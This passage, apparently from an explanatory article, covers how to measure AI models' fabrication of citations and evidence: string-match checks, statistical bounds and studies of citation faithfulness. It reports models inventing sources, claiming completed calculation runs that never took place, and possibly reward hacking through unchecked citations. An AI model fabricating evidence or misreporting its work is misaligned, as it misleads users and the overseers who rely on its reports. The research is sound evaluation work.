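The table compares four methods on the 211 labelled numbers. The model verifier, Claude Opus 5.5, received the annotators' guide, the passage from the paper and the checker's three best records.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere | 158 | 50 |
| Context score without decoys | 95 | 8 |
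| Context score and decoy test | 78 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 150 | 19 |

A plain search is nearly useless here because it accepts almost everything. The decoy test seems to add little on the labelled sample, which contained very few numbers that were missing from the files. To test for such numbers, the researchers altered 1,351 numbers by an amount the decoy test doesn't use. The context score alone accepted 18.9% of these false values, and adding the decoy test cut that to 1.3%.

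Alfaqeeh and colleagues stress that the model accepted nearly three times as many unsupported numbers as the checker. But the model also accepted about twice as many numbers overall. On the 129 numbers not used for tuning, 91 of the model's 102 acceptances were right, as were 51 of the checker's 57, or 89% for each. The two methods worked best together, with 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted being traceable.

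When the checker doesn't certify a number, that is weak evidence of a fault. Of the 126 labelled numbers it didn't certify, 80 were traceable. The checker often missed these because the sentence reported several results, which reduced its word overlap with the correct record, or because another record with a vague label scored higher.

Two annotators independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 94% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.89. It was 0.75 before the first annotator revised four labels after a consistency review done with an AI assistant. The second annotator had already chosen the revised label in all four cases. Both annotators belonged to the research team. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, only 75% stayed the same.

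The researchers also ran the checker on 99 submissions. It certified 76% and 63% of the numbers from two OpenAI agents, and 8% to 17% from each of the other seven. They attribute the gap to differences in the share of each agent's numbers that is traceable, because the checker certified about half of the traceable numbers in the labelled sample both for one of the OpenAI agents and for the rest. But if the checker certifies only half of the traceable numbers, and is right about 92% of those it certifies, it can't certify more than about 54% of any agent's numbers. It must have certified a larger share of the traceable numbers from the two OpenAI agents, perhaps because they labelled their results more clearly. Some of the gap may come from the kind of unequal error rates that Fiedler describes.

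The clerk can use the decoy test without labelling anything. She could change each record number slightly, confirm that the new number is wrong and run the search again. If the search often finds the altered numbers, a match is weak evidence that a record number is correct.

### How many slots are enough

If one slot in an answer is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too. A model that overlooked the contractor's letter, for example, might invent every detail that should have come from it. Five inventions in one answer are therefore weaker evidence about the model than five in separate answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows that the usual standard error is wrong for grouped questions, and the same applies to slots grouped by answer.

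The clerk can allow for this with a cluster bootstrap. If she has 200 answers, a program draws 200 at random from them, allowing repeats and keeping all the slots in each answer together. It then calculates the fabrication rate. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the rates gives an approximate confidence interval. For a corrected rate, each round should also redraw the data behind the sensitivity and specificity, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does. Rogan and Gladen's own interval is a poor substitute. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* attributes its weak performance to a normal approximation.

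The *design effect*, a formula from survey statistics that *GYROval* (2026) quotes, gives a rough idea of how much information the grouping costs:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*n̄* − 1)

Here *n̄* is the average number of slots per answer, and ρ measures how alike the slots in an answer are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five slots per answer and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 1,000 slots carry about as much information as 333 independent ones. The loss can be smaller in practice. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), resampling whole groups widened the intervals by 11% to 27% and did not change the models' ranking.

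Answers about the same documents can be related too. The 406 test items in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) came from only 34 documents, so its significance tests resampled whole documents. The clerk has just three documents, so she could ask hundreds of questions about them and still learn little about how the model handles other files. Even 34 groups may be too few for some standard methods. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 for these. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against confidence intervals based on a normal approximation when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that resamples whole groups and calculates how many items a comparison needs.

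Finding no fabrications doesn't show that the rate is zero. If a check finds none in *n* independent slots, the 95% upper bound, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives it for medical trials, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the check finds no fabrications in 150 slots, the 95% upper bound on the fabrication rate is 1.98%. A model that fabricated 2% of its entries would still have about a 5% chance of producing 150 sound entries in a row. If the 150 slots came from 30 answers, and the five slots in each answer were always all sound or all fabricated, there would be only 30 independent results and the bound would rise to 9.5%. The bound also rises if the check misses some fabrications. With independent slots and a sensitivity of 0.8, it would be about 2.5%.

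Telling two models apart takes more data. Suppose their true rates are *p*₁ = 5% and *p*₂ = 10%, with an average *p̄* of 7.5%. The clerk wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% *power*) with a test that would wrongly report one 5% of the time. The number of independent slots she needs from each model is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

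which comes to about 430. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* works through the same percentages for repeat surgery on broken ankles and arrives at 433 patients per group.

That figure assumes a perfect check. With the sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.97 used earlier, the flagged shares would be 7.6% and 12.2%. These shares are closer together than the true rates and more variable, so the clerk would need about 660 independent slots per model. A design effect of 3 raises that to 1,980 slots, or nearly 400 five-slot answers from each model.

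## What a match or a mismatch establishes

The clerk's program can only check whether a string occurs in a text. Any further conclusion depends on a premise she must establish another way.

| Result | Tempting conclusion | Extra premise it needs |
|---|---|---|
| No match | The string is absent from the searched text | None, if the program works |
| No match | The model fabricated the evidence | The clerk searched everything the model received, and her alias list is adequate |
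| No match | The claim is false | The documents would mention the item if the claim were true |
| No match | The model meant to deceive | Evidence about how the model produced the answer |
| Match | The string occurs in the cited document | None, if the program works |
| Match | The document supports the claim | Someone has compared the passage with the claim |
| Match | The document influenced the answer | The answer changes when the document changes |
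| Few mismatches in a test | The model seldom fabricates in ordinary use | The test resembles ordinary use |
| Fewer mismatches after training on the check | The model uses its sources better | A measure that the training didn't target also improves |

### When the string is missing

The program finds no "Harlow" in the three documents. The clerk has to consider everything else the model received before she calls the citation fabricated. If she had typed "my predecessor mentioned a Harlow survey" earlier in the conversation, the model could have repeated her words. The survey would still be an unsupported entity, but the model wouldn't have invented it. She also has to check whether the council filed the survey under another name that she overlooked.

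A claim can be true even if its citation is fabricated. The inspection log records rust on both cables, so corrosion may well have forced the closure even if nobody called Harlow surveyed the bridge. The absence of something from the documents is evidence against it only if they would have mentioned it had it been true. If the council had to list every survey it considered in its minutes, the absence of Harlow's survey would be good evidence that the council didn't consider one by Harlow.

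Models can also be right without evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gave models 300 claims to check but replaced the relevant evidence with items written for other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters still reached a verdict on 43 claims, and one with 27 billion on 21. Two set-ups that divided the work between several roles reached 38 and 25 verdicts. Between 63% and 81% of these verdicts agreed with the reference label. Some of this agreement is probably luck, since there are only a few possible verdicts, but it would usually have been a mistake to assume that an unsupported verdict was wrong.

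A string search is even less able to show whether a model intended to fabricate. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell real citations from fabricated ones using the internal values of a small model, Tülu 3 8B. On new questions it scored 0.886, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar classifier trained on ordinary true and false statements scored 0.434 on the citations. The model's internal values therefore contain some information related to fabrication, but Naboulsi declines to conclude that the model knows a citation is fake. That information could reflect, for example, how familiar a name is.

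### When the string is present

Suppose the contractor's letter also contains the sentence "If the council had replaced the cables in 2019, the bridge would be safe to use." Each answer below cites the correct document but misrepresents it.

| Error | Source | Answer | What the program finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong relation | "The council closed the footbridge at once on the advice of Northgate Civil Engineering." | Northgate Civil Engineering closed the footbridge on the council's advice. | The firm's name |
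| Reversed meaning | "Our engineer, Ilse Tarnwick, examined the cables on 3 May and advises closing the bridge." | Ilse Tarnwick, who examined the cables on 3 May, does not advise closing the bridge. | Her name and the date |
| Quotation out of context | "If the council had replaced the cables in 2019, the bridge would be safe to use." | The contractor considers the bridge safe, writing that "the bridge would be safe to use". | The whole quotation |

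The program reports "found in the cited source" every time, so the fabrication rate is 0%. Searching for more words wouldn't help much with the first answer, because nearly all its words are in the minutes. Requiring the model to quote whole sentences would make all three errors easier to spot, but someone would still have to read the sentences. The requirement would also fail if the qualification came in the next sentence, as in "The bridge is safe to use. That was our view until May."

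In technical work too, an answer can contain the correct names but state a wrong relation between them. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise on how smoke spreads that required a set of coefficients associated with Turner. GPT-5.5's answer stated that it used them, but its calculation used a different set, by Briggs. A search of the exercise for "Turner" would have found the name. The researchers could see the substitution only because the model had to submit its calculation as code.

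*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a case from live use in which Claude Fable 5 combined accurate tables of numbers with fabricated claims about structure. The paper uses this one case as an illustration and doesn't estimate a rate from it. The case is still a useful warning for the clerk, because a reader who has confirmed several figures may also trust the explanation beside them.

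### Whether the cited source influenced the answer

A citation can be correct even if the model made no use of the source. A model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite a supplied document that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this *post-rationalisation*. They define a citation as faithful if the cited document was among those the model received, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. The clerk's program can test the first condition and a careful reader can test the second, but neither can test the third from the answer alone.

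They tested for post-rationalisation by giving Command R+, a model built to answer from retrieved documents, real search questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. Then they asked the question again to see whether the model would cite the altered passage for that phrase.

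| Passage to which they added the phrase | Questions prepared | Altered passage cited |
|---|---|---|
| A random one | 1,344 | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The paper's claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness is based on the result for one kind of altered passage, not on all the model's citations. To calculate it, the researchers had to leave out answers that no longer contained the phrase. The 12% for random passages is 116 of 936 cases.

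The 12% is also the cleaner evidence, because a random passage that ends with "Emperor penguin" gives the model no reason to cite it, whereas a relevant passage might already contain useful information about penguins. In either case, the source the model originally cited could still have shaped the answer, so the experiment shows that matching words can attract a citation, but not that the answer came from memory. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, and they tested only one model.

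In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what triggers a citation in Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a similar sentence about something else. They then copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. If this made the model start or stop citing, the copied values mattered.

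They measured the model's preference for an opening square bracket, which begins a citation, over a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. The score for a patch is

(patched − distractor) / (relevant − distractor)

where each term is the strength of that preference in the run named. If the preference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the distractor and 1 after patching, the score is 3/6, so the patch restored half the difference.

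Changing the internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The model seems to mark a name in the question when the document also contains it. The values at the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. A 20% increase in the strength of the components that promote citation restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct, which suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes.

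But the design may exaggerate the role of name matching, because the irrelevant documents were about other subjects and checking for the name was enough to tell them from the relevant ones. A document about Uganda that didn't name its capital would be a harder test, and closer to the clerk's letter that mentions an engineer without naming her.

Removing the source is a more direct test of influence and doesn't require access to the model's internal values. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, called Fact-Ablated Evaluation. A model reads a claim and a set of numbered sentences, decides whether they support the claim, refute it or provide too little information, and lists the sentences it relied on. A program deletes those sentences and asks the model again, for four rounds.

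If *a*₀ is the model's accuracy with all the sentences and *a*₁ its accuracy after the first deletion, then

immediate sensitivity = 1 − *a*₁/*a*₀

The results below are for FEVER, a collection of claims checked against Wikipedia. The test uses only claims that the full evidence supports or refutes. A model that depended entirely on the sentences it cited would switch to "not enough information" once they were deleted, and its sensitivity would be 100%. The last column applies the same formula to accuracy after the fourth deletion.

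| Model | Accuracy with all sentences | Immediate sensitivity | Sensitivity after four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 54.9% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 75.2% | 98.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.2% | 67.0% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 43.8% | 67.9% |

Llama still gave the correct verdict on about 47% of the claims after the sentences it had cited were deleted. That doesn't prove it was relying on memory, because another sentence may have supported the same verdict. Repeated deletion makes such remaining support less likely but doesn't rule it out. After four rounds of deletion, GPT-4o mini's sensitivity was 78.2% on FEVER, whose claims are based on Wikipedia, and 99.1% on claims from scientific papers. Models have probably memorized more facts from Wikipedia, but Wikipedia articles may also repeat their main points more often.

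Another option is to replace the source. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) kept the facts of legal problems the same but swapped the named legal authority for an unrelated one. The seven open-weight models tested named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their explanations. The swap changed the verdict in no more than 21.7% of cases on one set of problems, and in 30% to 76.7% on the other three. Naming the right authority is therefore weak evidence that the verdict depended on it, although a verdict can reasonably survive the swap if the facts are enough to decide the case.

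The clerk can test whether the letter influences the model's answer with three versions already on hand: the original, one that names Colin Ferrand and one that names nobody. If the model repeatedly enters Tarnwick, Ferrand and "not in the sources" respectively, the letter must be determining its answer. This works because the names are invented, so the result wouldn't carry over to a question about a famous bridge.

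A reader checking a single answer can read the passage it cites. If the passage supports the claim, it does so however the model arrived at the claim. Whether the passage influenced the answer matters more if she plans to rely on the system later without reading every passage, because a model that answers from memory may keep giving the old answer after the documents change.

### Why word patterns give a lower bound

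Researchers can also use string matching to look for suspicious statements, such as a claim to have run a calculation that never took place. Ran and colleagues searched for such claims in answers to their 436 atmospheric science problems. The models either wrote a program for the researchers to run or worked out the answer in prose, so any answer that reported the output of a completed run was describing a run that hadn't happened.

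A scan for wording of this kind flagged 26 responses from eight model configurations. Following a written rule, two automated annotators classed a response as fabricated if it presented a completed run as fact, and as honest if it stated a plan, worked by hand or expressed uncertainty. The annotators agreed on 25 of the 26. Two experts read all ten responses classed as fabricated, along with the code and its real output, and confirmed every one. Ordinary grading of the final answers couldn't have distinguished these responses from calculation mistakes.

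Like Kwon's word lists, the scan finds only the expressions it covers, so the ten it found are a lower bound. It might catch "I ran the script and it returned 4.2" but miss "numerically, the solution comes out at 4.2", even if both make the same claim. The scan also covered only the models' responses, not their reasoning. Ran and colleagues therefore conclude only that the behaviour occurs and do not estimate how often.

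The lower bound also depends on the human review. Sixteen of the 26 flagged responses weren't fabrications, so the raw count would have overstated the number of fabrications found. Counts from such a scan are also a poor way to compare models. Of the ten confirmed cases, eight came from two older climate models, two came from Qwen 3.6 27B, and none came from the leading models. The leading models may not fabricate evidence, or they may word such claims in ways the scan doesn't cover.

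The clerk's check gives a lower bound on the number of bad entries for similar reasons. If she confirms every "not found" verdict by hand, she knows that at least that many entries are bad evidence. Entries that put a real name in the wrong relation are also bad evidence, but this count doesn't include them.

### From a test to ordinary use

The gaps that a missing-evidence test creates on purpose may be rare at the clerk's desk. Let *u* be the share of ordinary slots whose evidence is missing, *f*ₘ the share of those slots that the model fills with a fabrication, and *f*ₚ the corresponding share when the evidence is present. The expected share of all requested slots that contain a fabrication is

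*u* × *f*ₘ + (1 − *u*) × *f*ₚ

With *f*ₘ = 30%, *f*ₚ = 0.5% and evidence missing from 5% of slots (*u* = 5%), this comes to about 2%. If evidence were missing from 40% of slots, it would be about 12%. The clerk can estimate *u* by reading a sample of past questions, but the calculation assumes that the model behaves the same on her ordinary files as on the test files.

That assumption can fail when the evidence is harder to find. Sánchez wrote 41 questions about an invented collection of financial documents and ran each one three times on six leading models. In one condition the models received only the files containing the answer, and in the other they had to search the whole collection. All six were less accurate with the whole collection, by 4 to 18 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol tied for last with the selected files but came second with the whole collection, although the gaps between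 some models were small.

A model can also run out of searches before it finds evidence that is available. Claude Fable 5 never used up its search allowance with the selected files, but with the full collection it did so in 55% of runs and had to answer anyway. A model that hasn't found the right document by then is in the same position as one in a missing-evidence test. The study measured accuracy, not the fabrication rate, so it doesn't show how often models invent something in this situation.

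Sánchez scored responses with a program that accepted any containing the expected answer, and an audit found that several of his conclusions depended on this scoring method. Two of the 41 questions also had faults when checked against their source documents.

### When the check becomes the target

A low fabrication rate is weaker evidence of good sourcing if someone trained or selected the model to achieve it. A model that cites the right document for 95 of 100 claims and invents a source for the other five has a fabrication rate of 5%. A second model that attaches the title of one of the clerk's three documents to each claim at random has a rate of 0%, but it names the right document only about a third of the time. Training that rewards only a low fabrication rate would favour the second model.

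Choosing the instructions that produce the fewest fabrications can understate the fabrication rate, even without any training. Suppose the clerk tries 20 versions of her instructions, each on 100 independent slots, and the true fabrication rate is 5% for all of them. Each version has a 3.7% chance of producing at most one fabrication, so the chance that at least one version does is 1 − (1 − 0.037)²⁰, or 53%. She would choose that version and report a rate of 1% or less. Testing the chosen version on new documents would remove this bias.

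Deng and colleagues found that training can improve a model's citations without making the model depend on them. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on claims paired with the correct verdicts and evidence sentences. Its accuracy on FEVER rose from 83.1% to 96.2%, and it got better at choosing the right sentences. But its immediate sensitivity fell from 43.8% to 10.8%, and it still gave the correct verdict on about 86% of the claims after a program deleted the sentences it cited.

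Part of the explanation may be that the training examples contained no claims with insufficient evidence, so the model had no practice in using the equivalent of an escape value. When the researchers added examples with the evidence removed and "not enough information" as the correct response, sensitivity rose to 99.1% and accuracy barely changed. These examples used the same kind of deletion as the test, so the score is no longer independent evidence. The model did generalise to three other collections, with sensitivity above 92% on each, but its accuracy on climate claims was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after the ordinary training.

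Giving a model access to the check can also change how much evidence it offers. In the web-link study by Rao and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave an average of 46.4 links per question in the main test and 11.1 with the link checker, which was tested on a fifth of the questions. The share of dead links fell sharply, but a reader who wanted several sources may have lost some good ones. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged, in some cases over as many as 14 rounds.

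These examples raise the question of whether training encourages models to invent sources. If the people or programs that score answers during training give higher scores to answers with citations but don't check the citations, a model could score well with fake ones. This would be *reward hacking*, scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to represent. Naboulsi tested predictions of this idea in a pre-registered study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model.

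The study used 900 questions about US case law, scientific papers and medical research. A third were about well-known works, a third were about obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct citation. Twelve open-weight models from three families answered every question under four prompts. Each family included a base model, trained only to continue text, and versions from three later stages of training.

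The program looked up 40,840 citations in registers, and a model judge with web search reviewed those that the registers hadn't confirmed. In a sample of 150 citations labelled by hand, the judge and registers together were right about 72% of the time after weighting. They found 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of the citations they flagged were fabricated. Only 12 of the 20 register matches in the sample were sound, so Naboulsi had the judge review another 6,852 citations that the original plan would have accepted, and reported the results with and without this extra review.

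The judge also became more likely to class citations as fabricated during the study. The share rose from 37% early in the run to about 50% later, although the mix of material had hardly changed. Most tests found no sign that this shift affected the compared groups differently, but one test did, for the prompt that encouraged models to admit uncertainty. Naboulsi was also the only person who labelled citations by hand, so the exact rates are less reliable than the large differences between them.

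Changing the prompt but not the models gave the clearest result. The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

| Prompt | Base models | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| Question with a request for at least two citations | 0.8% | 73.7% |

Asking for citations lowered the rate by 8.3 percentage points in base models and raised it by 39.5 points in later versions, a difference of 47.8 points. Under the original plan for checking citations, the difference was 33.5 points. Longer answers don't explain the difference. In the later versions, a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources produced a rate about 28 points lower than the request for citations did.

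The base models often cited nothing, and one included a citation in only 5.3% of its answers, so they weren't necessarily more careful. When Naboulsi added three more models, the difference was still 41.5 points, but the new base model also fabricated more when asked for citations. The number of citations matters too, because one fake citation is enough to count an answer as fabricated.

The main prediction about training failed. Naboulsi reasoned that if models fabricate because fabrication is rewarded, it should rise most steeply during training on questions about obscure works, where a real citation is hard to produce but a fake one looks plausible. Fabrication on those questions did rise, from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final versions, but it rose about as steeply on questions about well-known works. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the planned size with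 twelve models, and an 83% chance with fifteen. With fifteen models, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction to the prediction.

Most of the rise also came early, when the models learned to imitate example answers. That stage uses no reward, which makes reward hacking less plausible as the main explanation. The models might have learned from the examples that a good answer includes references, but not learned how to find real ones.

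In a last experiment, Naboulsi tested whether a careless scorer would favour the later versions. The scorer was trained only on the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and publications looked. It rated the final version of a model above its base version in 86% of pairs from a model family it hadn't seen. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, the figure fell to 52%, and Naboulsi concludes that the scorer rewards little besides quantity. But 856 of those 904 pairs were ties, and the scorer rated the final version higher in 38 of the other 48. The appearance of citations may therefore matter as well, although 48 pairs are too few to tell. The experiment also shows only what such a scorer would favour, and companies may reward something different.

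Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". The later versions are better at following instructions, and that alone could produce the same pattern, since a model that has to supply two citations without being able to look any up will often invent them. Separating the two explanations would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards, for example one that counts all citations and one that counts only those that exist.
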